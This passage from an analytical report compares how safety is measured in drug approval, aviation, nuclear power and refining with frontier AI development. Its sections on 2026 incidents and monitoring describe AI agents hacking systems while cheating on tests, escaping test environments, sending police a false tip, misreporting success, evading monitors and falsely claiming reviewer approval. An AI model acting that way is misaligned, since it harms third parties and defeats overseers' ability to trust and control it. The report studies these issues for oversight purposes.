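Approval times depend heavily on the regulator's staffing. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers, and the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. This drop is not evidence that drug companies halved their safety effort. By the 2025 financial year, fees and public money together paid for 5,153 full-time drug review posts at the FDA. The agency lost many employees that year, yet The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* finds that most approvals still came within the usual six to 10 months. The FDA's own report shows, though, that it met eight of its 10 review goals, down from all 10 the year before.

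A careless company can have a longer approval time than a careful one, because a poor application can add a year or more. The FDA approved 68 percent of the standard applications from the 2024 financial year in the first round of review. The other applicants had to answer the FDA's objections or give up, and the agency takes up to six more months to review a resubmission with significant new data.

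Reviewers also take longer over novel products, as NuScale's two designs suggest. Politicians can speed up approval. In 2025 the FDA began offering selected companies a review in one or two months if their drugs served national priorities. Congress had barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern cockpit alert system, but it waived that deadline for two unfinished versions of the 737 MAX. Decisions like these can change a company's approval time by years, even if the company does nothing differently.

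### What AI developers must do before a release

No authority in the United States or the European Union has to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it. Approval time is therefore zero whether the developer tests the model for six months or not at all.

Some laws do require testing or documents:

| Place | Before or at release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and keep technical documents | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and impose fines |
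| California | Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Developers must report critical safety incidents, and the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| China | Companies must pass a security assessment and register a generative AI service before offering it to the public | Authorities can order changes or suspend the service |

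New York's law, which is similar to California's, takes effect in January 2027. California doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor. In the European Union, a voluntary code commits the companies that sign it to use outside evaluators in many cases. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and other leading developers signed in September 2026, is also voluntary, and Scripps News describes it as a commitment to self-police.

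China comes closest to prior approval, but its tests deal heavily with political and other banned content. A 2024 Chinese technical standard sets a minimum refusal rate of 95 percent for test questions that a model should refuse. The registration rule also doesn't cover models that companies use only internally. A Chinese developer's approval time would therefore mostly measure something other than protection against catastrophe.

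The power to withdraw a model after release is much weaker than the power to approve it beforehand. Under prior approval, the company has to show that its product is safe and bears the cost of any delay. A regulator that can only act after release has to find the problem first, and the public bears the harm until it does. The FAA has both powers, but it did not ground the 737 MAX until three days after the second crash. Withdrawal may not work at all for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because no regulator can recall the copies.

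*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law for AI that would go further. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This would still be a veto rather than an approval, because a company could presumably go ahead unless the government objected.

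Lifland (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026) supports that power but expects disputes over every use of it, because the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. Mowshowitz (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) worries that a company could comply with the rules only on paper. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to comply with California's law and another for its own use.

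The FDA can refuse a drug because people broadly agree on what a good trial looks like. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates what a comparable test of an AI model would involve. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 skilled groups could get dangerous help from a model, a developer would need about 3,000 groups to try to get such help and all fail, by the same rule of three used for side effects. If each group had $1 million to spend, the test would cost $3 billion, about 100 times as much as a large drug trial. This is one physician's rough estimate, and cheaper tests could still catch many problems, but an AI regulator would have to decide how much less testing than this to accept.

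### Delays that developers choose

AI developers have no regulatory approval times to measure, so the only measurable delays are the ones they impose on themselves. In November 2026, Anthropic moved staff to safety work and postponed the start of pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay saying that the company first wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model. WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The company also held back the general release of some advanced models.

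Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. Mathur notes that safety and security work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let an agency extend the period. The purpose is to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them.

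Outsiders can't easily verify Anthropic's pause in pretraining. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, probably the same one. This is better evidence, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could also check the dates if the company lets them see its training plans.

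A real delay can have little effect. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei concedes in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled how much each measure would delay AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

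| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14-day wait, kept up for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the model, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run waits, so the run starts later but uses better methods. A waiting period is shorter, but it applies to every new AI model and delays the research itself. Ranking the two measures by length would therefore put the six-week delay first, even though it has the smaller effect in this model. These estimates are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and the group would like AI research to pause altogether.

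Some developers would rather tie delays to results than to dates. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each company would set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but warns that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what models gain in the second stage of training, when they learn to solve problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. Under such a scheme, a company that solved its safety problems quickly would have no delay to report, even if it had invested more in safety than a company that was delayed.

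### What a delay costs

Days of delay can be compared with dollars of safety spending only once they are converted to dollars. Drug researchers conventionally do this by counting the return that investors could have earned elsewhere during the years of development. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen added nearly $1.2 billion for this to their estimate of the cost of an approved drug. That figure leaves out sales lost by starting late, and much of the development time it counts would have been needed without any regulator.

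For an AI model, lost sales probably matter more. Suppose a new model would add $400 million a month to its developer's profit for 12 months, until a rival releases a better one, but the developer postpones training by six weeks.

| What happens | Cost to the developer |
|---|---:|
| The model comes out six weeks late and the rival is on time | $600 million |
| Research continues, so the model comes out only two weeks late | About $200 million |
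| The rival is six weeks late as well | About $60 million |

In the last row, the developer earns the same $4.8 billion, only later, and loses about six weeks' interest at 10 percent a year. The same delay can therefore cost ten times as much, depending on what competitors do. A developer that waits alone gives up far more than one that waits because the law requires everyone to, which is a good reason to give more credit for voluntary delays and also why companies may prefer a law.

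Nobody outside Anthropic has the figures to fill in such a table for the company's delay. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, or about $7.7 billion every six weeks. This revenue is not the cost of the delay, because customers kept paying for existing models, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released two new ones on 9 November. The cost depends on what the next model would have earned, how late it will actually be, and what Anthropic did with the chips in the meantime. Withholding finished models could easily cost more than postponing the training of a new one. Amodei has said that keeping an earlier model, Mythos, from general release between February and June probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

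The stock market reaction doesn't show what the delay cost either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. Investors may have liked the caution, or doubted that the delay would cost much. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a set of global stock indexes.

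## Accident records, risk limits and graded indexes

Money, staff and delay matter only if they reduce harm, which accident counts measure more directly. But accident counts need a denominator, as budgets do, and the worst accidents are too rare for counts to be a useful measure.

### Exposure units

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity that could have caused one. Airlines measure exposure in flights, nuclear operators in reactor-years, and drug researchers in patients treated or patient-years (one patient taking a drug for one year). In the trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx, people taking the drug had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 among people taking a placebo.

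The choice of unit can reverse a safety ranking. NASA's space shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster, or about one in 68. But they covered about 540 million miles, mostly in orbit, or one fatal accident per 270 million miles. American road vehicles have roughly one fatal crash per 85 million miles, so by distance the shuttle looks three times as safe as a car. Distance is the wrong unit because nearly all the danger came during launch and re-entry. Airlines prefer to count accidents per flight rather than per mile because most happen near take-off or landing.

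Rates based on a few accidents also vary widely by chance. The airline trade association IATA counted one fatal accident in 37.7 million flights in 2023 and seven in 40.6 million in 2024. If the true average is four a year, about 9 percent of years will have one or none and about 11 percent will have seven or more. The rise is therefore weak evidence that flying became more dangerous.

Nuclear power has even less data. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 6,700 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count separately. With only three accidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000. The 95 American reactors would have to run for more than 300 years without a major accident to show, with 95 percent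 confidence and from that record alone, that the rate was below 1 in 10,000.

### The Texas City explosion

Companies that rarely have disasters often track minor accidents instead, on the assumption that both have the same causes. This practice failed at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. Liquid escaped through a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

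The refinery's injury rate in 2004 had been among the best in its history. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and cuts, which have little to do with the level of liquid in a tower. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury figures for evidence that it was controlling its major hazards.

A crude input measure would have given a better warning. In 1999 BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that cost-cutting and underinvestment had weakened the refinery's control of major hazards.

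The board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, to help create a standard for measuring that control. API published standard 754 in 2010. Its four tiers run from lagging indicators, which record past accidents, to leading indicators, which record weaknesses that could cause new ones.

| Tier | What companies count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with serious consequences | A leak that kills someone or starts a fire costing at least $100,000 |
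| 2 | Leaks with lesser consequences | A leak that starts a fire costing at least $2,500 |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure in a vessel exceeds its safe limit |
| 4 | Routine safety work | The share of inspections of critical equipment that are overdue |

Companies can publish rates for Tiers 1 and 2 per 200,000 hours worked, about a year's work for 100 people. This unit is convenient but crude. A refinery that automates half its jobs will double its rate even if it leaks no more than before. Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for use within a site, since plants define them differently.

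Leading indicators produce far more data than accident records, so managers don't have to wait for an explosion to find a problem. These indicators are also easier to misread. If a plant records more pressure problems, it may be running less safely or it may have installed better sensors. A manager whose bonus depends on having few overdue inspections can clear the list by rushing them.

### Numerical limits on risk

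A regulator can also set a limit on the estimated chance of an accident and check a design against it before any accident happens. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from several industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

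The aviation limit comes from accident records. Regulators started from about one serious accident per million flight-hours and attributed about a tenth of these to failures of aircraft systems, or one per 10 million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of that risk, or one per billion flight-hours.

These limits, unlike shares of spending, can be put on one scale. If an aircraft barely met the limit for all 100 failures, someone who flew 10 hours a year would face a yearly risk of 1 in a million, which British nuclear regulators would call broadly acceptable. A pilot who flew 900 hours would face 9 in 100,000, just below the level they consider unacceptable for the public.

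Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk instead. If an aircraft has three independent systems, needs only one of them, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in any hour, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is one in a billion. This calculation is wrong if a single fault can disable all three. Engineers can also misjudge how serious a failure would be. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a mistaken activation of MCAS, the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, so it classed that failure as "major" rather than catastrophic, and the one-in-a-billion limit never applied.

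AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which call for extra precautions once a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by capping how far a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage. They suggest using this limit to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

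Koessler and colleagues recommend this indirect procedure because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, which also undermines any cost per life saved for AI. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Someone must also decide how to weigh the benefits of AI, the cost of precautions and the uncertainty about both, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do this.

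Even a rough limit could improve decisions about safety spending. If every developer had the same limit, more money should go where the estimated risk exceeded it. A company that committed to a limit in advance would also find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it faced was acceptable.

### The intrusions of 2026 as data

AI developers now have some accidents on record. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems from a misconfigured test environment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another intrusion from its own tests of Anthropic's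 Mythos 5.

Safeguards failed in these incidents. Anthropic blames both its operational security and its models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A refinery would record such events as losses of containment.

Analysts can't use the incidents to rank the companies, partly because there is no agreed way to count them. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so an analyst could record one incident or 700. The developers don't seem to have published how many test runs gave their models a similar opportunity, and three intrusions in 1,000 runs would be much more alarming than three in 10 million. Anthropic's models were also running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so a rate from these tests wouldn't apply to the versions that customers use.

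The count also depends on how hard a company looks, because a company that never searches its logs has nothing to disclose. US airlines must notify federal investigators immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. AI developers have no such duty for most intrusions, because California's reporting law mainly covers events that injure people or substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe. In September, OpenAI voluntarily began publishing regular reports of unexpected model behaviour, Soni notes.

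Even a company that looks for incidents can find them late. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while completing example tasks on web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had exploited a flaw in a university's server and that other models had submitted real forms by mistake. Because Anthropic found and published these cases, its public record looks worse than a less open rival's would.

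Research that states its exposure unit is more useful. Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Chan and colleagues want companies to track incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight, and companies could report these as a rate per session.

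### One blocked action in 47,000

Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's monitor checked each action before the agent could carry it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month. Under the refinery standard, each blocked action would count as a Tier 3 event because it is a challenge to a safety system.

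The block rate is about 1,000 times lower than Zhang's 2 percent, but a session contains many actions. If a typical session had 1,000 actions and blocks were spread evenly among them, about 2 percent of sessions would include a block.

The rate depends on how often agents attempt something harmful, how many attempts the monitor catches, and how often it blocks something harmless:

blocked actions = harmful actions × share caught + false alarms

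Three very different situations would produce Anthropic's figure. The numbers in the table are invented, except for the total blocked, which is one in 47,000 converted to a rate per million actions.

| Harmful actions per million | Share caught | False alarms per million | Blocked per million | Harmful actions missed per million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 95% | 2 | 21 | 1 |
| 200 | 10% | 1 | 21 | 180 |
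| 1 | 100% | 20 | 21 | 0 |

In a month with a billion actions, the monitor could miss 1,000 harmful actions, 180,000 or none. If the block rate doubled next year, it might be because Claude was behaving worse, the monitor had improved, or engineers had made the monitor stricter. The rate would fall if agents divided the same work into smaller steps.

Anthropic could distinguish between some of these explanations. It could run the August monitor on later actions, which would keep detection roughly constant, or plant harmful actions and see how many the monitor catches. People could also check a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed. If 180 per million of those were harmful, checking about 17,000 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If one per million were harmful, they would need to check 3 million for the same chance.

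A second system already reviews transcripts afterwards. It flags one or two per 1,000, and about 50 urgent cases a week go to human reviewers. Counting how many of those cases involved a harmful action that the first monitor missed would be more informative than counting blocks.

Outsiders can avoid differences in monitoring by giving every model the same tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a 17-benchmark tracker from the safety company Gray Swan. In 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading. Google could therefore look careless or careful depending on the model and the test. Readers also can't tell from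 a good score how much work went into it or how the model behaves outside the test.

### The AI Safety Index

Graders can examine a company's practices without waiting for an accident. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the domains closest to their expertise, and the institute averaged their grades.

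| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
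| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and the current harms grade covers benchmark results, known incidents and military use. Safety frameworks are a company's written rules for managing severe risks. The existential safety grades, which are the lowest in the index, cover plans and research to control AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlights the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development.

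The evidence stops before the July intrusions, so the grades don't reflect them. The index also relies on what companies choose to disclose, and the Future of Life Institute assumes their official reports are true. It acknowledges that it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft. A company that does good work in private may therefore get a worse grade than one that publishes more.

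Two of the 10 indicators for information sharing reward cooperation with the institute. A company scores higher if it answers the survey and endorses an October 2025 statement the institute organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both may be worthwhile, but a company could invest heavily in safety and disagree with the statement.

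Small differences in the index mean little. Z.ai's overall score is 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's is 0.87. If all seven experts graded a domain and one of them raised Alibaba Cloud's grade in it by a full letter, the company's overall score would rise by 0.02 and pass Z.ai's. The graders also chose their own weights for the indicators, and their individual grades are confidential. Comparisons with the previous edition are uncertain too, because the institute added two indicators and one grader. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

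### What auditors could add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough check, in which independent auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, including training processes, records of safety decisions and the allocation of compute. With that access, they could verify Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research compute that goes to safety.

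The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on a company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

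Audit conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed, whereas an index grade stays in place until the next edition. But the index has the advantage of covering companies that refuse to cooperate. If audits remain voluntary, the most careless developers can avoid them.

Existing outside reviews fall well short of the proposal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR, where the three work, expects different terms in future.

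Anthropic has since chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Financial auditors have had similar conflicts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and a year later Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to be paid in new ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

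*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. How much these auditors find will depend on what the companies let them see.

### Do safety inputs reduce accidents?

A perfect audit could establish what a company spends on safety but not whether the spending prevents accidents. The best evidence on that question comes from other sectors and mostly concerns inspections and staffing.

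Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that it hadn't. Their 2012 paper in *Science* found that inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The random choice makes this strong evidence about the effect of a regulator's effort, but the study didn't measure what the employers spent on safety.

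In a 2014 paper in *The Lancet*, Aiken and colleagues studied nurse staffing using records of more than 420,000 surgical patients at 300 hospitals in nine European countries. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent higher odds of dying within 30 days of admission. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals, but hospitals with more nurses per patient may also be better in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

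Testing the effect of safety spending directly is harder because a company may spend more after an accident, which makes the spending look harmful. Feng's 2013 study of 47 completed building projects in Singapore, published in *Safety Science*, found that the effect of safety spending varied with the project's hazard level and safety culture. There is therefore little reason to expect a dollar of safety spending to have the same effect in two industries.

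Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to repeat the Californian study on them. To detect a 9.4 percent fall reliably, they would need about 1,600 accidents in each group. Airlines worldwide averaged four fatal accidents a year in 2023 and 2024, and at that rate it would take about 800 years to reach that number in both groups. No study seems to link an AI developer's safety spending or staffing to its incidents.

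Minor misbehaviour by AI agents is common enough for a randomised test of a new safeguard. At Zhang's rate of 2 percent, a test with 160,000 sessions could reliably detect a fall of about 9 percent. But Texas City had good figures for minor accidents, so a fall in minor misbehaviour wouldn't show that the risk of a catastrophe had fallen.
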